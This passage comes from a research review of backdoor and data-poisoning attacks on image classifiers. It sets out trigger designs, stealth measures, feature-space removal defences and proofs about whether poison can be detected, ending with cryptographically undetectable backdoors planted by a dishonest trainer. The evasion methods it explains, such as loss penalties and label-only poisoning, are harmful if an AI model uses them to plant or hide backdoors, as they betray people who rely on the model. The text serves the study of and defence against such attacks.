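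In the follow-up paper, *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li added a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move, on average, to match another. Training adjusts both the classifier and the noise network to keep this distance small between the features of clean and triggered images. The penalty compares the two groups as a whole because the trigger still has to change the features of each image.

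Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, used a simpler penalty:

loss = label errors + α(f̄ − f(T(x)))² + β × (number of changed values)

Here f(T(x)) is the feature vector of a triggered image, f̄ is the average feature vector of clean images in the target class, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The middle term pulls the feature vector of every triggered image towards that average. The last term keeps the trigger sparse. Each image value either stays the same or moves by exactly one step, because image files store whole steps and rounding can distort such small fractional changes. On road signs, the trigger changed about 0.7 per cent of the values and succeeded 99.87 per cent of the time, while clean accuracy fell from 98.06 to 97.61 per cent. On faces, it changed about 2.2 per cent of the values.

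Qi and colleagues accept that attackers with this much control can make poisoned and clean images indistinguishable inside the model. But the filters of 2018 to 2021 are for a defender who has a suspect training set and will train a new model on it. That defender uses an ordinary loss function, so the attacker's penalty never takes effect. Someone who buys a finished model could receive one trained with the penalty, but often has no training set to filter.

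### Ten attacks, measured in three ways

By 2026 researchers were using "stealthy" to describe triggers that people overlook, poisoned images whose features blend in with those of clean images, and backdoors that leave no conspicuous neurons. In October 2026 Tajalli and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these properties so far. They ran ten attacks on four image datasets, using two poisoning rates for nine of the attacks, and produced 76 backdoored ResNet18 models. They repeated part of the comparison on two other model designs.

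For each model, they measured the footprint in the images, the features and the weights. The feature measures include the silhouette score and a score for how far triggered images shift along the directions that best distinguish them from clean ones. The weight measures estimate how strongly a channel, a group of neurons that each respond to one kind of visual detail, can affect later layers and how much its activity changes when the trigger appears.

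The table gives each attack's average rank for each kind of footprint, on a scale where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Images | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Overlay | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Qi and colleagues' adapted patches | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Qi and colleagues' adapted overlay | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
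| Computed pattern, correct labels (Narcissus) | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Computed pattern, correct labels (Grond) | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Warp (WaNet) | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Fewer shades (BppAttack) | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Change of style (DFST) | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Patch, with the model edited directly (DFBA) | Model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

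No single attack was the least conspicuous in the images, the features and the weights alike. BppAttack changed the images least, the adapted patches stood out least among the features, and Grond left the smallest trace in the weights, as its designers intended. Grond was also the best compromise, but its changes to the images were close to the middle of the range in size.

On CIFAR-10, the overlay changed the images much more than the warp did, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.0 dB against the warp's 31.5 dB. But when 5 per cent of the training set was poisoned, the warp changed the activity of the network's last convolutional layer about three and a half times as much as the overlay did. A defender who inspects images is therefore more likely to catch the overlay than the warp, while the reverse is true for one who inspects neurons.

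Tajalli and colleagues found almost no relation between image and feature footprints (about −0.1). The rank correlation between image and weight footprints was −0.28 when they compared models within each dataset and −0.24 when they pooled the datasets. They describe this as a trade-off, in which attacks that make smaller changes to the image often leave a more concentrated trace inside the model.

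The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the evidence that the footprints are distinct. Several of the 76 models share the same attack, so they are not independent. When Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole attacks, the plausible range for the image–weight correlation was −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. By the same method, measures of the same kind clearly agreed with one another more than with measures of other kinds, by an average of 0.50 (plausible range 0.28 to 0.62).

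One measure may also exaggerate the trade-off. The strongest link between images and weights uses a score that divides a channel's response to the trigger in the backdoored model by its response in a clean model. A large trigger also disturbs the clean model, which raises the divisor and can lower the score. The division keeps a trigger from scoring high just because it is large, but it may also produce some of the negative correlation.

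### Does a warp separate?

In 2021 Nguyen and Tran reported that warped and clean images overlapped completely when scored along one direction in feature space. Tajalli and colleagues found a silhouette score of 0.38 for the warp on CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The overlay scored 0.47 and the patch 0.51, so the warp separated less than either but still separated noticeably. The two results are compatible, because two groups can overlap along one direction and still lie apart along others.

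These scores are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who measured distances between the full feature vectors. Tajalli and colleagues first compressed the features into a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances.

The map also showed that the warped images did not form a single group. Warped cats gathered in one place, warped ships in another, and so on. The silhouette score treats all of them as one cluster, which could misrepresent an attack whose poisoned images scatter in this way. Tajalli and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that takes the original classes one at a time. It adds the average radius of the clean target class to that of, say, the warped cats, and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres:

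(radius of clean group + radius of poisoned group) / distance between centres

A higher value means more overlap. The warp averaged 0.64, which corresponds to a distance between centres of about one and a half times the sum of the two radii. The warped images were mostly separate, even by a measure designed for this situation. The overlay overlapped slightly more, at 0.74, and the patch slightly less, at 0.57. But rankings of attacks by their overlap on the map agreed only moderately with rankings based on the full features, so small differences mean little.

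The adapted overlay's advantage over the plain one also depends on the measure. With 0.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the adapted overlay had a silhouette score of 0.15, against 0.28 for the plain overlay, which supports Qi and colleagues' finding. But on the second feature measure the two were nearly equal, at 2.10 and 2.08.

Tajalli and colleagues also compared the footprints with the results of ten defences on two of the datasets. After adjusting for dataset and backdoor strength, they found that each kind of footprint was most closely linked to the success of defences that look for it. No single measure predicted how an attack would fare against all ten.

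Most of these measures are research tools rather than detectors. All but one require clean images and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned examples, and a defender usually has neither the trigger nor the list.

### Why failed attacks look stealthy

If a network never learns the backdoor, it still classifies a cat image with the trigger as a cat. The trigger hardly moves the image in feature space and no neurons respond strongly to it, so every measure taken inside the model shows only a small effect.

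With 5 per cent of the Tiny ImageNet training data poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, and the triggered images shifted by 1.36 on the second feature measure. With 0.3 per cent poisoned, it succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and the shift was 0.05. Without the success rate, the second result would look like an exceptionally well-hidden backdoor.

The same effect appeared when Tajalli and colleagues ran the warping attack five times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting point. The success rate ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent, and the two weaker backdoors left smaller footprints. Over the same five runs, the success rates of the overlay, the patch and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point. Results from one run of a warping attack therefore need some caution.

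Excluding the 15 models whose backdoors worked less than 60 per cent of the time did not change which attacks had the smallest footprints. With a stricter limit of 80 per cent, though, the attacks with the smallest footprints in features and in weights each had only one model left. The researchers retrained those two attacks 14 times with new starting points and target classes. Each attack still had a smaller footprint than every comparison model on two measures of its kind (features or weights), but its values overlapped with the others on a third.

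Among the attacks that worked, those that left the smallest traces in the model's features or weights usually succeeded somewhat less often. Attacks that changed the images least showed almost no such drop. BppAttack made the smallest image changes and still succeeded nearly every time on several datasets.

The network's design also affects whether an attack works. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The first two networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. The third is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate to each other.

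| Trigger | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overlay | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Warp | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| Fewer shades | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |

The transformer failed to learn the two triggers that people find hardest to see, so both left very small feature footprints in it. The crude overlay worked in every model. These results do not show that transformers in general are safe from subtle triggers, because Tajalli and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on small images, and it reached only about 81 per cent accuracy on clean data, compared with 95 per cent for ResNet18. A stronger transformer, such as one pretrained on a large collection of photographs, might learn the warp.

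### Removing a backdoor through the features

A defender who has a finished model can also look for the shift that the trigger causes in feature space and train the model to ignore it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate this shift without knowing the trigger or having any poisoned images. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of clean images, which in their tests was 5 per cent of the size of the training set.

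Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that sends every image to one class. Iwahana and colleagues search for a small shift in feature space that does the same. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that satisfies

(w_k − w_j) · (h + s) ≥ 0

for the feature vector h of every clean image and for every other class j. Here w_k and w_j are the weights that the network's last layer uses to score the two classes. The condition means that once s is added, class k scores at least as high as any other class.

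A backdoor should make this vector unusually short for the target class, because the network has learned a single shift that moves the features of any kind of image into that class. The trigger's shape in the image does not matter, because even a warp, which no fixed patch can reproduce, moves the features.

To find the target class, the researchers measure how many standard deviations each class's vector length is from the average. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.60 for the overlay, −2.91 for the warp and −2.62 for LIRA, while the next class never scored below −0.6. The target-class scores are close to −3, the lowest possible with ten classes. The lowest score in a clean model was −1.48.

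However, the threshold has to suit the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one class in a clean model scored −2.45, which would have raised a false alarm at the CIFAR-10 threshold of −2. Iwahana and colleagues used −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender without clean models for comparison might have trouble choosing a threshold.

Once they have the vector for the target class, they add it to the features of clean images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway. They also continue ordinary training on the clean images to preserve accuracy. In these tests, the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the training data:

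| Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack success before and after (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy before and after (%) | Road signs: attack success before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 → 10.88 | 93.81 → 92.03 | 100 → 6.78 |
| Overlay | 99.91 → 1.69 | 93.29 → 91.84 | 99.50 → 7.06 |
| Warp | 99.59 → 0.52 | 93.41 → 92.39 | 97.07 → 0.00 |
| LIRA | 99.98 → 0.11 | 94.29 → 92.80 | 99.91 → 0.00 |

Of these four triggers, the two faintest, the warp and LIRA, were the easiest to remove on both datasets. The patch was the hardest on CIFAR-10, while on road signs the overlay was slightly harder than the patch. This is further evidence that hiding a trigger from people does not protect it from a defence that works on features. But none of the six attacks in the main comparison penalises separation in feature space, so the results do not show how well the method would work against the follow-up to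 LIRA.

Iwahana and colleagues' averages only partly support their claim that their method outperforms existing ones. On CIFAR-10, an older method called FT-SAM had a slightly lower average attack success rate than the new method (2.02 per cent against 2.43) and slightly higher accuracy. On road signs, FT-SAM did much worse, and the overlay still succeeded 60.78 per cent of the time. But another older method, SAU, cut the average there to 0.09 per cent, against 2.39 for the new method. The new method's advantage is that it did fairly well on both datasets with little loss of accuracy.

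### Other triggers for the same backdoor

All these success rates are for the attacker's original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong test because other changes to the image can activate the same backdoor.

Their argument also starts from the shift in feature space. They average the features of clean images and of the same images with the trigger, and take the direction from the first average to the second:

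d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

To check that this direction matters, they ran 100 clean CIFAR-10 images through a model with a patch backdoor and gradually moved the images' features along d. The average probability of the target class started at about 7 per cent. It reached about 90 per cent at 60 per cent of the distance that the real trigger would move the features, and nearly 100 per cent at the full distance.

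A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which the network reduces to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels can produce nearly the same shift in the features. Abad and colleagues searched for such changes one image at a time, rewarding those that produced the target label and moved the features along d. The search succeeded on more than 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for models with patch, overlay and warp backdoors, without changing any value by more than 32 steps out of 255.

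They then repaired the models with NAD and with BAN, a method that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons with the most harmful noise it can find. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 afterwards, in per cent:

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
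| Overlay | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Warp | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |

After both repairs, the original triggers had almost no effect, which is the usual test of success. But the new triggers still worked on most images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs break the link between one trigger and the target label but leave the vulnerable region of feature space in place.

These results do not fully support that conclusion, because Abad and colleagues do not report the same search for new triggers on a model that never had a backdoor. They did apply the original triggers to clean models, where the triggers had no effect. But small changes computed for a particular image can fool ordinary networks too, as Lukas and Kerschbaum had pointed out, so it is unclear how much of the 63 to 88 per cent comes from the backdoor and how much from weaknesses that every such network has. Rewarding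 movement along d does not separate the two either, because genuine images of the target class may also lie in roughly that direction.

A simpler search that ignored d gives some evidence that the backdoor contributes. On Tiny ImageNet, with changes of at most 8 steps, the search reached the target label for 91.5 per cent of images in a model with an overlay backdoor, 50.6 per cent with a warp and 34.5 per cent with a patch. These rates should have been closer if the search were exploiting only ordinary weaknesses. The overlay may have made the model more vulnerable than the other triggers did, but each figure comes from a single model.

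The new triggers are also harder to use than the original, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals and must compute a separate change for every image, whereas anyone can apply a fixed overlay to any picture. Feng and colleagues' results with *Lilith* point to a more practical threat, since their variants worked on a network the attacker had never seen.

Removing one new trigger did not help the defender much. Abad and colleagues generated new triggers for models with patch, overlay and warp backdoors on CIFAR-10, then trained the models to label those altered images correctly. When they searched for triggers again, the search still succeeded on more than 95 per cent of images. They recommend that defenders target the region of feature space instead of individual triggers. Iwahana and colleagues do something similar when they train a model to ignore a shift in its features.

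Having many triggers can also help a defender, because any change that activates the backdoor is enough to reveal it, even if it differs from the attacker's exact pattern. But the defender has to search towards each class in turn. When Abad and colleagues searched for changes that would cause any mistake, the changes rarely led backdoored CIFAR-10 models to predict the target class. For the warp, the target class accounted for about 1 per cent of the results, so a defender who only looked at which classes the errors fell into would have no reason to suspect it.

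## 2021–2025: Whether poisoned data can be detected in principle

Every detector described so far misses some attacks. Several groups asked whether any detector could catch every attack. Some concluded that none can, while others proved that a defender can detect any poison that works. These results depend on different assumptions about the defender, the attack and the data.

### Room for a second rule

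Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a backdoor is possible. They consider a two-class problem in which the learner picks a rule with the fewest errors on the training data from a fixed set. One rule in the set labels all genuine data correctly. The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and gives them the other class's label.

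Manoj and Blum's analysis centres on memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate groups of inputs to which the learner could assign any labels while still agreeing with the correct rule on genuine data with probability 1. Such groups have to lie where genuine data practically never fall. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if some available trigger moves its inputs into such a group, and impossible otherwise. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

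If some available rule can label every genuine input correctly and also give every triggered input the target label, that rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner will choose a rule that makes no training errors. With enough poisoned examples, any rule without training errors also gives the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs. The number needed depends on how flexible the set of rules is but not on the amount of clean data, so the poison can be a tiny share of a large dataset. If no available rule can do both, any rule that gives the target label to all the triggered inputs must mislabel some genuine ones. A large clean dataset will include some of those, so no rule will fit all the training data.

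No backdoor can succeed if the data fill a disc and each rule divides the disc with a straight line through its centre. Tilting the correct line even slightly puts a wedge of genuine data on the wrong side. Manoj and Blum prove a similar result for convex shapes in any number of dimensions.

The answer changes when the data vary in only s of d possible directions. A linear rule then has a capacity of at least d − s, because it can use the other directions without affecting any genuine example. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 30 of their 3,072 directions, a linear rule would have room for at least 3,042 backdoors. When the data leave enough directions unused, the attacker does not need to know the data, because a random pattern, much like a faint noise overlay, will lie mostly in the unused directions.

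### Filtering poison and learning in spite of it

Manoj and Blum also show that a defender who knows every trigger the attacker might use could use adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right label under the worst permitted change to each input. The model must label a clean stop sign correctly even when any permitted trigger is added, but the poisoned examples give stop signs with the trigger a different label. With enough poison, the training error therefore stays high and the defender rejects the dataset. If the error is low, the model resists the backdoor. In a trial on handwritten digits, the error rose with the share of poison, as expected.

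Manoj and Blum then compare removing enough poison for adversarial training to work on the remaining data with learning a model that resists every permitted trigger directly from the poisoned data. An algorithm for either task gives an algorithm for the other. A defender who can filter the data can then train on what remains. In the other direction, a resistant model disagrees with the false labels, so the defender can use it to find them. The proof of this second direction covers datasets in which up to a sixth of the data is poisoned, and it needs a learner that tolerates twice as much poison as the filter has to handle. They call this gap a limitation of their analysis.

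If the equivalence holds, a training method that resists backdoors without deleting any data still faces the difficulty of filtering. But the defender must list in advance the triggers an attacker may use. A limit on the size of the change is enough to cover a faint additive pattern. Warps, reflections and colour shifts can change pixel values much more, so a list based on small changes would miss them.

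### The size and direction of a trigger

Manoj and Blum's theory shows whether a trigger can work but not how large it must be. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* addresses the required size for triggers that add the same pattern to every input. The paper counts an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink with more data as fast as an ordinary model's errors.

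The poisoned model's error comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning from limited data and from the overlap between triggered and clean inputs. A larger trigger reduces the overlap. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which clean data become rare fastest. If the data follow a bell curve, this is the direction of least variance.

In a direction with standard deviation σ, the density of clean data at distance s from the centre falls roughly as e^(−s²/2σ²). If an ordinary model's error shrinks as n^(−γ) with n training examples, the overlap has to shrink at least as fast, which requires roughly

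s² ≥ 2γσ² ln n

The theorem does not specify the constants but gives the same growth, with s proportional to √(ln n). Going from 50,000 to 5 million examples therefore raises the required trigger size by only about 19 per cent. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, σ is 0 and an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds.

In a simulation with two features, the backdoor made the fewest errors when the trigger pointed in the direction of lower variance. On CIFAR-10, the warp and the two adapted attacks by Qi and colleagues made larger relative changes along low-variance dimensions than BadNets did.

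A defender who knew how clean data vary would notice the trigger most easily in the direction that suits the attacker best. SPECTRE relies on this when it rescales features by their natural variation.

### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

The triggered inputs described so far lie in regions where clean data are rare. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that a trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. Some cats wear hats in real photographs, so there is no obvious basis for a detector to reject the poisoned ones.

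An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature a model uses.

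Finding a small patch that controls a model does not prove that anyone planted it, because normally trained models can have backdoors too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched downloaded models for these natural backdoors, meaning fixed changes to an input that make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They found 315 in 56 image and text models, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made the model assign 93.82 per cent of the test images to a single class. The main cause of natural backdoors was the composition of the training data. The owner may want to repair the model whether or not the backdoor was planted.

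Khaddaj and colleagues also set out what existing defences assume. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's latent space, some that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. An attacker can evade each defence by breaking its assumption.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one that is tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on images with some feature, when k training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

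s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture containing sky hardly matters. A working backdoor must take g from a low value without poison to a high value with it, so the curve has to be steep somewhere in between.

Because the defender does not know which feature to measure, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training image affects the model's score on every other image. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a weight for each pair of images. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight between images that share it, minus the average weight they receive from all other images. The detector looks for the group of images that most increase the model's scores for one another's labels.

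They prove that the poisoned images are the best such group if the trigger is stronger than any other feature by a sufficient margin and the weights are accurate enough. Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they run an approximate search many times and remove the images that appear most often in its results, a method the proof does not cover.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, some with false labels and some with correct ones. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 10.67 and 75.58 per cent of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83 to 85 per cent correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did better on six of the eight attacks. It did much worse on one that used correct labels, with 71.27 per cent of triggered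 images classified correctly, against 84.66 per cent for the newer method. This is probably because it assumes that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned images do.

One experiment shows that this detector can miss a backdoor that is too easy to learn. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, a random half of the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the model to learn the trigger fully, so one more example made no difference. The trigger's estimated strength was therefore close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training each model on 30 per cent of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993, but the researchers found the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

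The method also takes a lot of computation, since each experiment required 100,000 trained models. The theory doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, but the attacks tested followed BadNets and the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, so the results provide little evidence about overlays or warps.

### A proof that no detector works against everything

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal detection is impossible. In their model, clean and poisoned examples come from different distributions, and the detector has to decide whether a dataset contains any poison. Clean and poisoned datasets are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time.

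A defender who knows both the clean and poisoned distributions can calculate which one makes the data more likely, and no test does better. The main theorem concerns a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly but not the attack. It assumes that the two distributions overlap very little, which should help the defender.

The proof imagines clean data in which all possible images are equally common. The attacker secretly draws a list of M images from this distribution and takes every poisoned example from the list. The list contains only a tiny share of all possible images, so the two distributions barely overlap. But unless the same image comes up twice, a dataset of N examples drawn this way is statistically just like a clean one. Averaged over all possible lists, any detector's error rate is at least

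½ e^(−N² / (M − N))

so there must be at least one list for which it is that high. With 50,000 examples and a list of a trillion images, the error rate is at least 49.9 per cent.

The CIFAR-10 format allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, so the attacker can make the list as long as necessary. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a defender would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples to reduce the error rate to 10 per cent against every attack. The bound is only about 10 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. They also prove that universal detection is possible when there are few enough different examples and plenty of data, because the defender can count how often each example appears.

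The theorem is sound, but the attack in its proof is not a working backdoor, because the poisoned examples are ordinary clean ones from a secret list and a model trained on them would not learn a trigger. Real photographs also differ greatly from images picked at random from all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise.

A second example in the paper is closer to a real attack. The detector measures each point along one fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction can shift and relabel points without changing that curve. In a test on 150 points with a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, the attack moved the classifier's boundary and the detector did not flag it. The example shows how to evade one known test, and a different test might have caught the attack. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific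 scenarios, and conclude that every detector must assume something about the attacker or the data.

### A test that uses trusted data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) shows that poisoning can be detected if the defender has clean data and the attack works. The detection method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of plausible labels instead of just one. For each possible label, it calculates the share of reference examples that fit the model at least as badly as the new image would with that label, and keeps the label if this share exceeds a threshold ε. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label at least 1 − ε of the time.

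The defender computes one set of labels from trusted data and another from suspect data. If both datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain the correct label at least (1 − ε)² of the time. They therefore have no label in common at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

of the time, or 9.75 per cent when ε is 0.05. The defender treats an image as poisoned if the two sets have no label in common.

Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an image if, once the trigger is added, the trusted data rule out the target label and the suspect data rule out every other label. The labels that the two datasets leave possible then cannot overlap, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. An attack that only makes the target label the most likely of several plausible ones might escape detection. The paper's inequality applies to two clean datasets, so it limits false alarms, although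 the paper presents it as a limit on missed attacks.

They tested patches of 7 × 7 pixels, using 500 clean and 500 triggered images. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.05, in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.002 | 68.95 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 97.57 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.81 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
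| 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The test missed fewer triggered images as the backdoor became stronger, which is consistent with the theory. The network saw many more different poisoned images during training than the rates in the table imply, because the researchers poisoned a new random set of images in every pass through the data. The test also flagged 9.8 per cent of triggered images when the suspect data contained no poison, so it was partly reacting to the patch itself.

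The defender needs both trusted data and a triggered image to test. In these experiments, the trusted data were the entire training set before poisoning. That suits someone guarding a dataset that was once clean, but not someone collecting photographs from strangers. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how little clean data would be enough.

### Why the results are compatible

The negative and positive results give the defender different information and define a backdoor differently:

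| Result | What the defender has | Must the attack work? | Can the trigger occur in clean data? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | Training data and a list of possible triggers | Yes | Practically never | The defender can reject the data or learn a resistant model |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, general argument | Training data | Yes | Yes | A trigger looks like any other feature |
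| Khaddaj and colleagues, detector | Training data, and the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature | Yes | Yes, if no natural feature is as strong | The defender can find the poison |
| Pichler and colleagues | Training data and the exact clean distribution | No | Yes | No detector beats guessing against every attack |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Suspect data, trusted data and a triggered image | Yes | Yes, unless it already produces the target label | The defender can detect the attack |

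The secret list in Pichler and colleagues' proof would not count as an attack under Esfandiari and colleagues' definition, because it does not change the model's answers. Neither would the tennis ball, since a model trained on trusted data already gives the target label. But Khaddaj and colleagues' detector might well flag the tennis balls, because it looks for strong features rather than evidence of tampering.

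### A filter that honest people also use

For example, one trigger that Tao and colleagues describe is Instagram's Gotham filter, which gives a picture a grey tone. Suppose a collection has 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes, and honest contributors have used the filter on 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the classes. An attacker then applies the filter to 150 pictures that don't show aeroplanes and labels them "aeroplane".

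Most of the filtered pictures are clean, so the filter alone is not evidence of poisoning. But 250 of the 1,150 filtered pictures are labelled "aeroplane", when a defender would expect about 115. The excess is about 13 standard deviations, which is obvious to anyone who thinks to check this filter. Looking at the 250 pictures would also reveal 150 false labels.

The correctly labelled filtered pictures also make the backdoor harder to plant. A model that called every filtered picture an aeroplane would be wrong on 900 correctly labelled ones. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the filter cannot work as a backdoor trigger, because filtered pictures are part of the genuine data. This limit is less strict in real training, but Qi and colleagues also found that correctly labelled images with the trigger weaken an attack.

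The attacker could instead apply the filter to 150 genuine photographs of aeroplanes and keep their labels. A club of plane-spotters who liked the filter could have produced exactly the same files, so no test of the files can distinguish the two cases, however much computing power the defender has. Only records of who supplied the pictures, and why, could do so.

The defender can still find out whether the filter pushes the model towards "aeroplane". Trusted photographs from another source would help, because a model trained on them would not make the same association. If the trusted photographs came from the same plane-spotters, that model might make it too, and comparing the two models would not reveal it. The association could be harmful whether or not anyone intended it, so a defender who cares about the model's behaviour may not need to know which is true.

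### Changing only the labels

An attacker can also poison training data without changing any image. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, consider a dishonest annotator who can change only the labels. The annotator finds a feature that some images already share, such as a background colour, and assigns the target label to the images that show it most strongly.

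To succeed more than half the time, earlier attacks of this kind often lowered clean accuracy by over 8 percentage points on average. Ordinary test images also contain the chosen feature, so the model misclassifies some of them. Xu and colleagues therefore look for a feature that is easy to detect but unrelated to the class.

The attacker trains an image generator with an on/off switch. One network pushes the generated pictures to look like real ones, and a second predicts from a picture whether the switch was on. Both also receive the picture's class, which makes the switch more likely to control something other than the class. The attacker then uses the second network to score the real training images and relabels those that most resemble pictures generated with the switch on. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has the generator redraw a picture with the switch on.

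If the model fails to give the target label to a share δ of real images like the selected ones, and the generated images differ from those by a statistical distance ε, the attack success rate is at least

1 − δ − ε

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues report relabelling 0.5 per cent of the images outside the target class, which would be about 225.

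This is the limiting case of an inconspicuous trigger, because the training pictures are identical to the clean ones. A filter that checks only the pictures, whether their pixels or their frequencies, cannot detect the poisoning. A careful second annotator could still catch the false labels. The attacker also has to alter the pictures used to trigger the backdoor, and must give the generator the correct class of each one.

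### When the trainer is dishonest

The most far-reaching negative result concerns an attacker who trains the model, not one who only poisons its data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, meaning no efficient test can distinguish the model from one trained without a backdoor. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

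One method can add a backdoor to any model by using digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The method does not guarantee this for someone who can read the model's code.

A second method hides the backdoor even from a customer who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training starts by choosing random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and follows the prescribed algorithm, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. To recognise the pattern in these numbers, the customer would have to solve one of the hard problems.

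The training data in this second attack are clean, so even a perfect data filter would find nothing. An attacker who can only poison the data could not carry it out, because the victim chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, informally and without proof, that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectability, given the success of spectral signatures. Spectral signatures missed many of the global triggers tested later. But a backdoor is undetectable under their definition only if every efficient test fails, and SPECTRE found most of the poison in several attacks that spectral signatures missed.

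Goldwasser and colleagues suggest guarding against a dishonest trainer by requiring proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. Such a proof would not protect against poisoned data, because a model trained exactly as agreed will still learn whatever backdoor the data contain.

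## 2021–2026: Text, image-text models and learned world models

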